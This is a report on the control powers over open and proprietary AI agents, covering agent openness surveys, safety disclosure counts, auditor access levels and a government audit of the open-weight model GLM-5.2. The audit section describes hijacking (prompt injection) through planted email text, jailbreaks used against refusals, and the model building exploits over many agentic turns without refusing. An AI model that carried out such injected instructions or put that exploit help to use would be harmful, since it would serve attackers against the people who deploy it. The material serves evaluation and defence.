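# Open-source and proprietary AI agents: who can inspect, modify, monitor and withdraw them

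## The parts of an AI agent and what it means for each to be open

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan and take actions, such as running commands or sending email, with limited human input. Some agents are products that one company builds, runs and keeps private. Others are built from published parts that anyone can download and change. Many combine the two, such as published software that sends requests to a private model. Who can examine, change, monitor, fix or withdraw a part depends largely on whether its developer publishes it.

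The debate over openness has mostly been about models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that downloadable models enable wider research and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also warns that users can remove these models' safeguards and that developers can hardly monitor what happens next. Both points apply to agents, but a model is only one part of an agent, and the other parts can be open or closed independently of it.

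### Inside an agent

By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that ordinary use does not change. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) explains that the model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The software around the model, called the harness, writes the prompts, runs the tools, stores the sessions and enforces the limits on what the agent may do.

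A harness works in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness checks that request against its rules, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of another request. Grootendorst's teaching example, TinyAgent, does this in about 600 lines of Python.

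The same model behaves differently in different harnesses, though nobody has measured the effect well. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) reports a test in which one model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, with success rates from 68% to 88%. If each task ran once, the range is 17 to 22 tasks. The test comes from Composio, a company that sells tools for agents. It is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it illustrates why a developer who publishes a model's weights has not published an agent.

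Models can be open to different degrees. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by models that users reach through an app, models that programmers can call from their own software through an interface (an API), and models that customers can also fine-tune, meaning train further, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. After these come models whose weights anyone can download. People usually call everything before that point "closed", although a customer with fine-tuning access can change a model's behaviour considerably without having a copy of the weights.

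The harness is ordinary software, so it is open if its source code is public under a licence that lets people change and share it. Tools are functions that the harness can call, such as a browser or a connection to a mailbox, and add-ons are packages of tools or instructions that other people have written. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a published standard. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found it in 20 of the 30 prominent agents it documented. A service that connects through this open standard, such as a bank's payment system, does not itself become open.

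The model keeps nothing, so an agent's memory is text that the harness saves and feeds back in. Its instructions are also text, some from the harness's developer and some from the user. For memory and instructions, openness should mean that the people the agent works for can read and edit the text, not that it is published, since no firm wants summaries of its correspondence on a public website. They can do both if the text is in plain files on their own disk, but on a vendor's service they see only as much of it as the vendor displays.

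A licence cannot make a server open, so what matters is who runs it. The operator can usually read the traffic and switch the machine off. User accounts work similarly. An agent needs one account to reach a model on someone else's servers, and others, such as at a mail provider or bank, to do anything useful. Anyone who can suspend one of those accounts can stop all or part of the agent without touching its code.

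### Open source, open-weight and merely readable

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Licences can restrict users further. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) describes developers who forbid customers to train other models on the output, or who require a new licence once some condition is met. It also cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do.

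The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that approves open-source software licences, has a stricter test for AI. People must be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to supply three things:

- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
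- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The last requirement is for a full description of the training data, not for every item in it. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (Schneier on Security, 2024) objects that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that permits secret data "makes no sense". The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison in its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It argues that privacy and copyright law often let a developer train on data, such as medical records, that it may not pass on, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Each side seems right about a different use. The weights and code are enough for much of the work of adapting a model, but finding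 out whether a particular document was used in training, or whether anyone planted something harmful in the data, requires the data itself rather than a description.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases instead of passing or failing them. White and colleagues, who designed it, separate two questions that the word "open" runs together. Completeness is how many of the components a developer has released. Openness is whether the licences on those components let people use them freely. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the foundation's AI branch, sorts the components into three cumulative classes:

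| Class | What the developer releases | What a user can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, descriptions of the model and its data | Run, adapt and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling Model | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing, and the test data | Study the training process and check benchmark claims |
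| I, Open Science Model | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and weights saved during training | Audit the model from end to end and reproduce a similar one |

The Open Source Initiative's test falls somewhere between Class II and Class I. It requires the code that prepared the data, which the framework requires only for Class I, but not all of the datasets.

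Two older models show why the separation is useful. Mistral released the weights of Mixtral under a permissive licence, yet Mixtral failed when volunteers tried out the Open Source Initiative's criteria, because too much of what went into it was missing. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, came with its data and code but under a licence that restricts use. The volunteers thought it would probably pass if those terms changed. (The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models.)

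Harnesses can also fall between open source and proprietary. Dify, a popular platform for building agents, publishes its code under a modified licence with conditions on branding and on hosting it for several customers at once. *AI Agent OSS, curated*, from the directory Agents-OSS, therefore lists it as "source-available rather than open source". The distinction may not matter to a security researcher, who can still read the code, but a company that wants to sell a hosted service built on Dify has to take the licence conditions into account.

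### Four deployment forms

In the rest of this report, the developer builds the model or the harness, the deployer puts the agent to use, and the host runs the servers. Sometimes one company fills two or all three of these roles.

In a **vendor-controlled agent**, the harness and the model are both closed, and the model runs on servers the vendor controls. OpenAI's dots, which launched in September 2026, are an example. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

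An **open harness on a closed model** is published agent software that sends its requests to a private model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is one example. It is among the minority of agents in Staufer and colleagues' index with a public harness, and it usually uses OpenAI's closed models. Google's Gemini CLI has the same arrangement.

A **third-party-hosted open model** is an open-weight model served by a company that did not develop it. A programmer might run OpenCode, an open coding harness, on a laptop and connect it to a DeepSeek model on the servers of Together AI, which rents out access. Hosting is convenient, and it also lets people use models they could not run themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve, so many users can download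 them but not run them.

A **self-hosted agent** runs an open-weight model and an open harness on machines the user controls. TinyAgent, a small example, turns a copy of Google's Gemma 4 on the user's computer into an agent. For daily work, a user would more likely choose a fuller harness such as Hermes or OpenClaw, which add chat connections, personal memory and scheduled tasks.

Many agents fall between these categories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a closed harness that runs in a terminal on the user's machine, while the model runs on remote servers. The user can watch it work on local files and can stop the process, but has no licence to modify the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents for teams that are "powered by Codex" and run in OpenAI's cloud. A customer can read the public Codex code but cannot confirm from it exactly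 what runs on those servers. Staufer and colleagues describe how, in HubSpot's agent builder for businesses, Breeze, HubSpot controls the software that coordinates the agent, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer configures the result, so no party sees the whole system.

### Who holds which power

The table below shows who holds each of five powers under each form. Inspecting means reading the code, the weights or the instructions, and modifying means changing them. Monitoring means seeing what the agent does in use. Repairing means getting a correction into agents that people are already running, and withdrawing means ending the use of an agent or a model. For the third-party-hosted form, the table assumes that the deployer runs an open harness on its own machine.

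| Form | Inspect | Modify | Monitor | Repair | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-controlled agent | Vendor; deployer sees settings and displayed logs | Vendor; deployer within the settings | Vendor; deployer through displayed logs | Vendor, for all customers at once | Vendor, for everyone; deployer, for its own use |
| Open harness on a closed model | Harness: anyone. Model: vendor | Harness: anyone, on their own copy. Model: vendor | Deployer sees actions; vendor sees requests to the model | Harness: deployer installs fixes. Model: vendor | Vendor can cut off the model; nobody can recall the harness |
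| Third-party-hosted open model | Weights and harness: anyone. Serving set-up: host | Anyone, on their own copy; host, on the copy it serves | Deployer sees actions; host sees requests; model developer sees neither | Developer publishes a new version; host decides when to serve it | Host can stop its own service; nobody can recall the weights |
| Self-hosted agent | Deployer, and anyone else who downloads the parts | Deployer | Deployer alone | Deployer, by installing or writing fixes | Deployer, on its own machines only |

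A firm with the power to inspect, modify, monitor or withdraw an agent may not be able to use that power well. For example, it may have all of the agent's code but nobody on staff who can read it.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm of forty people gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox and to a payment connection at its bank. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the firm's purchase orders and pays the ones that match. The firm's instructions allow it to pay known suppliers less than €2,000 without asking. An email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier, with an invoice for €1,800 and a new bank account number. The agent pays the invoice, and the money goes to a fraudster.

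The example is plausible. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester whose agent, called a dot, noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it once the tester approved. However, requesting a payment is much safer than making one.

The rules behind the bad payment are in several places. The firm wrote the €2,000 threshold into the instructions. The harness contains the code that determines which actions need a person's approval. The model's weights determine how readily it flags a changed account number, but even someone with the whole weights file can't read a rule in it the way they would read a sentence.

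If the agent is vendor-controlled, the firm can read its own threshold and little else. Its administrator can tighten whatever the settings cover, perhaps by requiring approval for every payment. If the settings have no option for "telephone the supplier when the account number changes", the firm has to ask the vendor to add one and wait. Once the vendor adds the check, every customer can have it the same day. Only the vendor's staff are in a position to notice the same fraudulent account number at dozens of firms, provided that their privacy terms allow them to look.

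An open harness lets the firm's programmer read the approval code, see that it compares the sum and the supplier's name but not the account number, and add the missing check. The check works even when the model is fooled, because the harness, not the model, sends the payment order. The programmer still cannot examine the model that accepted the email as genuine, or prevent its vendor from replacing it with a version that behaves differently. The vendor receives the text of the invoice and the model's request to pay it. It can also suspend the firm's account, which stops the agent until someone connects another model.

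Moving to a third-party host splits the vendor's powers between the host and the developer that trained the model. The host receives the invoices and can cut the firm off. The developer neither learns of the payment nor has any way to stop the service. If the developer publishes a version that is better at spotting forged invoices, the firm benefits only once the host starts serving it. But the firm can take the same weights to another host, or train its own copy on past invoices.

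When the firm hosts everything itself, only the firm and its bank see the payment. The firm can change any part of the agent, and no AI provider can shut the agent down. The firm is also solely responsible for monitoring it. If nobody switched on logging, the firm may not learn of a misdirected payment until it sees its bank statement, or until the real supplier asks weeks later why it hasn't been paid.

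Under all four forms, the bank account belongs to the firm, which can revoke the agent's access to it within minutes, whichever model the agent uses. This prevents further payments, but recovering the €1,800 now depends on the bank.

### Publication cannot be undone

A developer can publish private weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing the risks of open-weight models. Their framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, which releases open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to play the point down.

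Open-weight models are hard to withdraw because people can copy them. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model from its site, and Bengio and colleagues think that this is a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can use a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. Copying also makes these models harder to repair. The developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can correct it for everybody.

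Harness code is just as hard to recall, although its maintainers can put later versions under stricter terms. Closed weights stay closed only if nobody steals them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft. But a stolen copy would be as permanent as a published one, and the developer would have had no chance to prepare the model for release.

A developer can release a model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are released, so a developer unsure of what its model can do has a reason to wait. In the meantime, researchers and small companies that would have used the weights go without them. Permanence benefits deployers, because a firm that uses a downloaded model to pay its invoices can keep running it after the developer raises its prices or goes out of business.

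## How openness varies across agent developers

Most of the best-known agents offer nothing that a firm can download and keep. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that 23 were fully closed. The other seven had a public harness.

Openness also doesn't reliably indicate how much a developer discloses about safety. Some companies that publish both code and weights say almost nothing about how they tested them, while Claude Code, which has the most complete safety documentation in the Index, is closed.

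### How the Index chose its agents

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate agents, which they found by running research queries through language models and cross-checked against other lists. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task without help and be able to change something in its surroundings, not just talk to the user. It also needed some evidence of importance, such as 10,000 online searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable by people without engineering skills.

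For each of the 30 agents that qualified, the researchers filled in 45 fields, from the developer's legal name to the agent's emergency stop. They used only public information, as it stood on 31 December 2025, and ran no tests of their own. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied and only four sent substantial comments. An empty field means the researchers found no public information, so a company that runs careful safety tests but keeps the results private looks the same in the Index as one that runs none.

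The selection rules exclude tools that only write code and tools that need an engineer to set them up. Many open projects are one or the other, so seven in 30 is not the open share of all agents. Aider, Cline, AutoGPT, OpenHands and SWE-agent all have public code and were candidates, but none was selected. The cut-off also falls just before OpenClaw, an open harness, became popular in early 2026. A survey of everything that programmers run would probably find a larger open share.

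*The AI Agent Index* (2025), an earlier edition, covers agents as of 31 December 2024, according to Casper, Bailey and colleagues in *Further Details*. It found a similar imbalance, with plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions can't show whether disclosure improved during 2025, because only nine fields carried over unchanged, according to the newer edition's *Further Details* page. The earlier edition also covered more agents from academic groups, which answered the researchers' questions more readily than companies did.

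### Seven public harnesses and three model families

The seven agents with a public harness are Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n's agent builder, OpenAI's Codex and Writer's Action Agent. They are quite different products. Codex and Gemini CLI work in a programmer's terminal. Browser Use fills in web forms and collects data from websites. Customers can run it themselves or pay for a cloud version. Mobile-Agent operates phones and computers using screenshots.

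The developers of three of the seven have also released a model. Alibaba has published GUI-Owl, the model behind Mobile-Agent, and Writer's entry in the Index describes its Palmyra model as open source. ByteDance offers the weights of its model for operating computers on Hugging Face. According to ByteDance's *UI TARS 72B SFT* page, this one model handles perception, reasoning and memory "without predefined workflows or manual rules". That design puts more of the agent in the weights and less in code, so reading the public harness reveals less about how the agent will behave.

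At most 24 of the 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, since five come from Chinese companies that use their own models and Writer uses Palmyra. Staufer and colleagues conclude that "nearly all" depend on them, which is a little strong. Most of the market for prominent agents still relies on three companies, so a price rise, an outage or a worse version of a model at any of them would affect many products at once. One advantage of this concentration is that evaluators have only a few models to study. Nine agents explicitly let users choose between model providers, which gives customers some bargaining power, but a firm that switches from Claude to GPT is still using a closed model.

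### What developers disclose about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover the following:

- guardrails, meaning limits on harmful actions;
- sandboxing, meaning isolation from the rest of a computer or network;
- the risks that the developer evaluated;
- the results of its own safety tests;
- testing by outsiders;
- benchmark scores;
- a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities;
- known incidents.

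Of the 240 fields across 30 agents, 135 are empty. Chat agents have the smallest share of empty fields, at 44% (42 of 96), followed by browser agents at 60% (24 of 40) and enterprise agents, which automate business tasks, at 66% (69 of 104). Browser agents and deployed enterprise agents should have a smaller share than chat agents, because they tend to act with the least supervision.

Enterprise vendors publish mostly data-security certificates. These can assure the firm using an agent to pay invoices that the vendor handles its data properly, but they don't show how often the agent accepts a forged invoice. Staufer and colleagues also found that platforms for building agents tend to offer guardrails as optional modules, so the customer has to decide which ones to use.

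Developers document their agents' guardrails more often than their safety test results. They provide some documentation of guardrails for 21 of the 30 agents, but disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

The AI Agent Index lists four systems as having their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes these cards as formal documents that cover an agent's autonomy, behaviour and real-world risks. Four is a generous count, because Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a Google model rather than one of the 30 products, and Claude Code's entry relies on the card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card has a section on misuse of agents. The AI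 Agent Index site counts the same four among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, so most of the 13 disclose no safety evaluation of the agent as a whole.

Claude Code is the only agent with something in all eight fields. Moonshot's Kimi OK Computer and the agent Manus have only one filled field each. These totals are a rough measure, so a difference of one or two fields between agents means very little. A field counts as filled whether it holds a detailed test report or a link. An agent with no known incidents can't reach eight, because its field for known incidents counts as a gap, while Claude Code's is filled by a reference to a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the gaps in Staufer and colleagues' chart of individual fields add up to 133, not 135.

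### Open and closed harnesses on the same eight fields

If developers who publish their agent's harness also tend to disclose more, agents with public harnesses should have fuller safety entries in the AI Agent Index. The table below compares five such agents with two closed ones. It counts the filled fields in the entries for *Codex*, *Gemini CLI*, *Browser Use*, *Mobile-Agent*, *Action Agent* and *Agent Builder*, OpenAI's closed tool for designing agents.

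| Agent | Harness | Model | Safety fields filled, out of 8 | Which fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | Closed | 8 | All |
| Codex | Public | Closed | 6 | All but vulnerability reporting and incidents |
| Gemini CLI | Public | Closed | 6 | All but outside testing and incidents |
| Browser Use | Public | User's choice | 2 | Sandboxing, vulnerability reporting |
| Mobile-Agent | Public | Published | 2 | Sandboxing, benchmarks |
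| Action Agent | Public | Listed as open source | 2 | Guardrails, sandboxing |
| Agent Builder | Closed | Closed | 2 | Guardrails, sandboxing |

The seven agents with a public harness have between 39% and 57% of their fields filled, compared with 40% to 45% for the 23 closed agents. The five public-harness agents in the table have 18 of their 40 fields filled. The other two, from n8n and ByteDance, must have between two and seven each, because only Claude Code has eight and only Kimi OK Computer and Manus have one. Depending on those two counts, the open group is anywhere from 6 percentage points behind the closed group to 17 ahead.

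The mix of products makes little difference to this. If each of the seven had the average score for its type, they would have 23 or 24 filled fields between them. They actually have 22 to 32.

The developer seems to matter more than the licence. OpenAI and Google write long safety documents for their models, which help fill in the entries for Codex and Gemini CLI. Three of Gemini CLI's six filled fields just point to the cards for its underlying models. Browser Use, Alibaba and Writer have no comparable documents in their entries, and their agents have two filled fields each. OpenAI's Agent Builder also has two, so even one developer can be inconsistent.

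Three agents are enough to show that publishing a harness does not guarantee safety documentation, and Claude Code shows that a developer can provide that documentation while keeping its harness closed. But seven agents are too few to show whether opening a harness makes a typical developer more forthcoming. Larger companies may be more likely both to publish a harness and to write system cards, and the Index has too few open agents to separate the effect of company size from that of openness.

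### Transparency among model developers

A second survey, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies that make foundation models on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, the model itself and its use after release. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 41. IBM scored highest at 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for lowest at 14.

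The five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight closed developers on average, both overall and in every area of the survey. But with only five companies in the open group, a single company can change its average considerably. Replacing IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, with a company at the overall average of 41 would lower the group's average by about 11 points. Three far more prominent open-weight developers did poorly, with DeepSeek scoring 32, Alibaba scoring 26, and Meta also in the bottom half.

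Most scores fell from the previous edition. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. This is partly because the researchers made the test harder, adding indicators and raising the standard for several old ones. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. For six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers had to collect the information themselves, which may have lowered those companies' scores. Anthropic was also one of the six, but among the companies scored in all three editions it rose from fifth place in 2023 to second.

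### Publishing an artefact and disclosing a practice

Distinguishing artefacts from practices makes both surveys easier to interpret. An artefact is something other people can run or read, such as a weights file or a code repository. A practice is something the developer does, such as choosing training data, testing for dangerous abilities or investigating an incident. Releasing an artefact reveals some practices but leaves others hidden.

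Anyone who downloads a model can work out its size and structure, which is probably one reason open-weight developers score better. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, according to Stanford CRFM. A weights file does not list the training documents or record the results of the developer's safety tests, so the developer has to document those separately. Training data remains one of the areas where companies disclose least.

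An open release makes it harder for a developer to report how its model is used. A developer that serves its own model can count its users and study what they do, but it cannot do this for copies on other people's machines. This excuses some missing information about use, but not missing information about what happened before the release, when the developer had the only copy.

Moonshot publishes model weights but discloses little about its safety practices. The directory gentic.news lists its Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 models, from January and April 2026, as having open weights. Moonshot's agent product, Kimi OK Computer, had only one of the eight safety fields filled at the end of 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Claude Code's harness and model closed but publishes test results.

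Whether released weights or published test results are more useful depends on who is using them. A safety researcher can run tests on Mobile-Agent that Alibaba never published, and so doesn't have to rely on Alibaba's own results. The same researcher can read what Anthropic reports about Claude Code but has fewer ways to check it. A forty-person firm that wants an agent to pay its invoices probably has nobody who could test a model for susceptibility to forged emails, so a published test result would help it more than downloadable weights. There is no technical reason why a developer that releases weights could not also publish its test results.

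Openness also differs between countries. Staufer and colleagues found that Chinese developers publish fewer safety frameworks than American ones, although they report one framework among five Chinese agents in their text and 40%, or two, in their chart. They name Z.ai as the exception and warn that the Chinese companies may comply with standards without publicly documenting it. Several of these companies publish weights, which American developers of the leading closed models do not, so calling either group "more transparent" would be misleading without specifying what it is more transparent about.

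### What developers publish in 2026

By late 2026, most large developers published some parts of their systems and kept others private, as the next table shows. The entries for Mobile-Agent, Claude Code, OK Computer, Agent Builder and Z.ai's AutoGLM describe them as of December 2025, and the other entries date from 2026.

| Developer | Models | Agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | GUI-Owl published | Mobile-Agent published |
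| Anthropic | Claude closed | Claude Code closed |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight models | DeepSeek Harness published |
| Google | Gemma 4 published; Gemini closed | Gemini CLI published |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 published | OK Computer closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra closed | Codex published; dots and Agent Builder closed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 published | AutoGLM closed |

Neither Meta nor xAI had an agent among the 30 in the Index. Stanford CRFM still classed Meta as an open-weight developer in December 2025, despite its falling score.

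The table shows that developers differ in which part of an agent they publish. OpenAI and Google publish a harness but keep their strongest models private. Moonshot and Z.ai publish models, but their own agent products were closed when Staufer and colleagues examined them. DeepSeek now publishes both a model and a harness. The newsletter rickhigh reports that DeepSeek Harness is available under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and that users can replace every layer, including the model, tools, sandbox and agent loop. A firm can therefore build a self-hosted agent entirely from DeepSeek's parts, though it would still know little about how DeepSeek trained the model, given the company's score of 32.

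According to rickhigh, OpenAI also encourages other companies to build products on its harness, the loop that runs Codex, which it offers under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. These companies' programs can follow each event as it happens, cancel a running task and ask a person before the agent writes to a file.

Companies have a commercial reason to publish a harness, since free software can bring customers to something they sell. Google came close to saying this in its 2025 *Gemini CLI* announcement, where it promised developers "the most direct path from your prompt to our model". The software is free, and Google can charge for heavier use of the model. Browser Use similarly offers a free framework and paid cloud plans, and Alibaba both publishes GUI-Owl and offers it through its own developer platform. This motive doesn't make the code any less open, but it suggests that a company will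 keep publishing a harness only while it helps to sell the model or the hosting.

According to the *Gemini CLI* page on Terminal Trove, a directory of command-line tools, Google is moving the product to a separate tool called Antigravity CLI, and Gemini CLI will stop working for free, Pro and Ultra accounts on 18 June 2026. The code is still public under Apache 2.0, and the *Gemini CLI* page on Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, still lists the project as active and open source. It also lists access with a paid API key, which is not among the account types that Terminal Trove says will lose service. After the cutoff, someone who relied on a free account still has a complete, legal copy of the harness, but to keep using it they need to pay for a key or adapt the code to another model.

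## Inspection: what outside auditors can learn at each level of access

When a developer publishes no test results, outsiders can sometimes run the tests themselves. Anyone with an account can give an agent tasks and watch what it does, but to learn why it acts that way, or what else it might do, they need the weights, the code or the company's files. For this, the firm with the invoice agent relies on auditors, meaning outside researchers or public bodies that examine a system and report what they find.

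Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor's access limits how good an audit can be. At the time, as far as the public knew, outsiders audited the leading closed models by sending them queries and reading the output, with at most some summary documentation. They argued that such audits miss too much, and that nobody can interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had.

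### Five levels of access

With queries alone, which Casper and colleagues call black-box access, an auditor can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. If the invoice agent rejects a thousand forged invoices in a test, it might still pay the next one, because nobody can try every possible email. An auditor who sees a refusal also can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

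Queries still have advantages that deeper access lacks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should at least include them, because they are easy to repeat and show how the system would behave in practice. A worrying pattern inside a model might never affect what the product does.

If the developer switches off its filters for the auditor, the same queries measure what the model can do rather than what the product lets people do with it. An auditor needs this measurement to estimate how much damage a stolen or badly filtered model could cause. Even these tests may understate what the model can do, because it is still trained to refuse some requests.

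An auditor with the weights has what Casper and colleagues call white-box access. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures much more efficiently than by guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether abilities the developer suppressed come back, and examine the model's internal activity while it runs.

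Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it doesn't seem to flatter them. An auditor with access to the weights can check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of a user saying they are conservative or liberal. If there is no trace, the model can't be adjusting its answers to that information, which is much stronger evidence than a collection of conversations without flattery. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading internal activity were imperfect when they wrote.

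From the harness code, auditors can learn more practical things, such as which actions an agent can take without approval, what it records and where it sends data. Casper and colleagues, writing mainly about models, treat source code as one kind of background information, but for agents it deserves its own level of access. A programmer can spot the missing account-number check in the invoice example by reading the code, while someone testing the agent from outside would first have to think of trying that particular fraud.

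Company records, including training data, internal test results, design documents and logs of what agents have done, let an auditor investigate what a model learned from, what faults its developer knew about and what happened when people used it. Casper and colleagues call access to such records "outside-the-box". They cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful material and child abuse content that earlier users of the data had overlooked.

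Not every level of access includes the ones below it. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, full access to the weights allows every kind of attack and internal examination, but no checks on data or development methods. Publishing the weights therefore lets anyone examine the model, while the developer still controls access to information about how it was made. A closed developer can instead show an auditor its records without handing over the model.

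A developer can also let auditors work on the weights without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. Auditors can therefore examine a closed model thoroughly if the developer agrees.

### GLM-5.2: an audit without the developer's permission

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had audited it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without needing Z.ai's permission. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that the model was running properly. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking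 or refusals, so the audit supplied the missing information on those subjects.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, which it accessed through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions of the closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled. One of these tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The closed models might have scored lower if their safeguards had been on and had blocked them. Outsiders can't turn off these safeguards themselves, so CAISI needed the companies' cooperation to test the closed models this way.

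For the security and refusal tests, CAISI used the closed models with the filters the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2 without adding any filters, as a self-hosting user would. This is a reasonable way to test what people use, although it compares complete products with a bare model. It also means a closed model's capability and refusal scores come from two different versions of it.

#### Hijacking

Hijacking, also called prompt injection, means hiding text in something an agent reads so that the agent follows an attacker's instructions. CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained such text. CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

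CAISI also used an automated system that continually generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. The first result is more solid, but an attacker who can adapt will also try attacks that aren't on a public list.

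These results are somewhat encouraging for the firm with the invoice agent, because its agent reads emails from strangers and many hijacking attempts would arrive that way. However, the forged invoice in the example contains a false account number and no hidden instructions, so a model that resists every hijacking attempt could still treat the number as genuine.

#### Refusals

CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

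On ten ExploitBench tasks, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused. The tasks required it to develop working attacks as an agent, over as many as 300 turns, and didn't mention any harmful intent. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive hacking when the request isn't framed as overtly malicious. Defenders also write such attacks to test their own systems, so refusing every time would hinder their work.

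Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused one task in ten at random would still refuse none of the ten about a third of the time. The tasks also all involve the same piece of software. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 usually helps with this kind of work, but weak evidence about other kinds. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

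#### What CAISI did with the weights

CAISI had the model's weights, which Casper and colleagues call white-box access, but the tests it reports consist of prompts and responses, which is close to what they call a black-box audit. It didn't test a version with the trained-in refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

The weights were still useful because they gave CAISI a fixed version that nobody could change during the tests. Other people can also test the same weights, which matters because CAISI is part of the US government and the US is competing with China over AI. They can't repeat all of CAISI's tests exactly, since several of the test sets are private.

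Testing a fixed file also limits what the results cover. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own service or on any third-party host, and it warns that those versions may give different results, especially for security and safeguards. For example, a host might add filters or run a more heavily compressed copy. A firm that rents GLM-5.2 from a host therefore can't assume that CAISI's hijacking result applies to that service.

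### What the weights leave out

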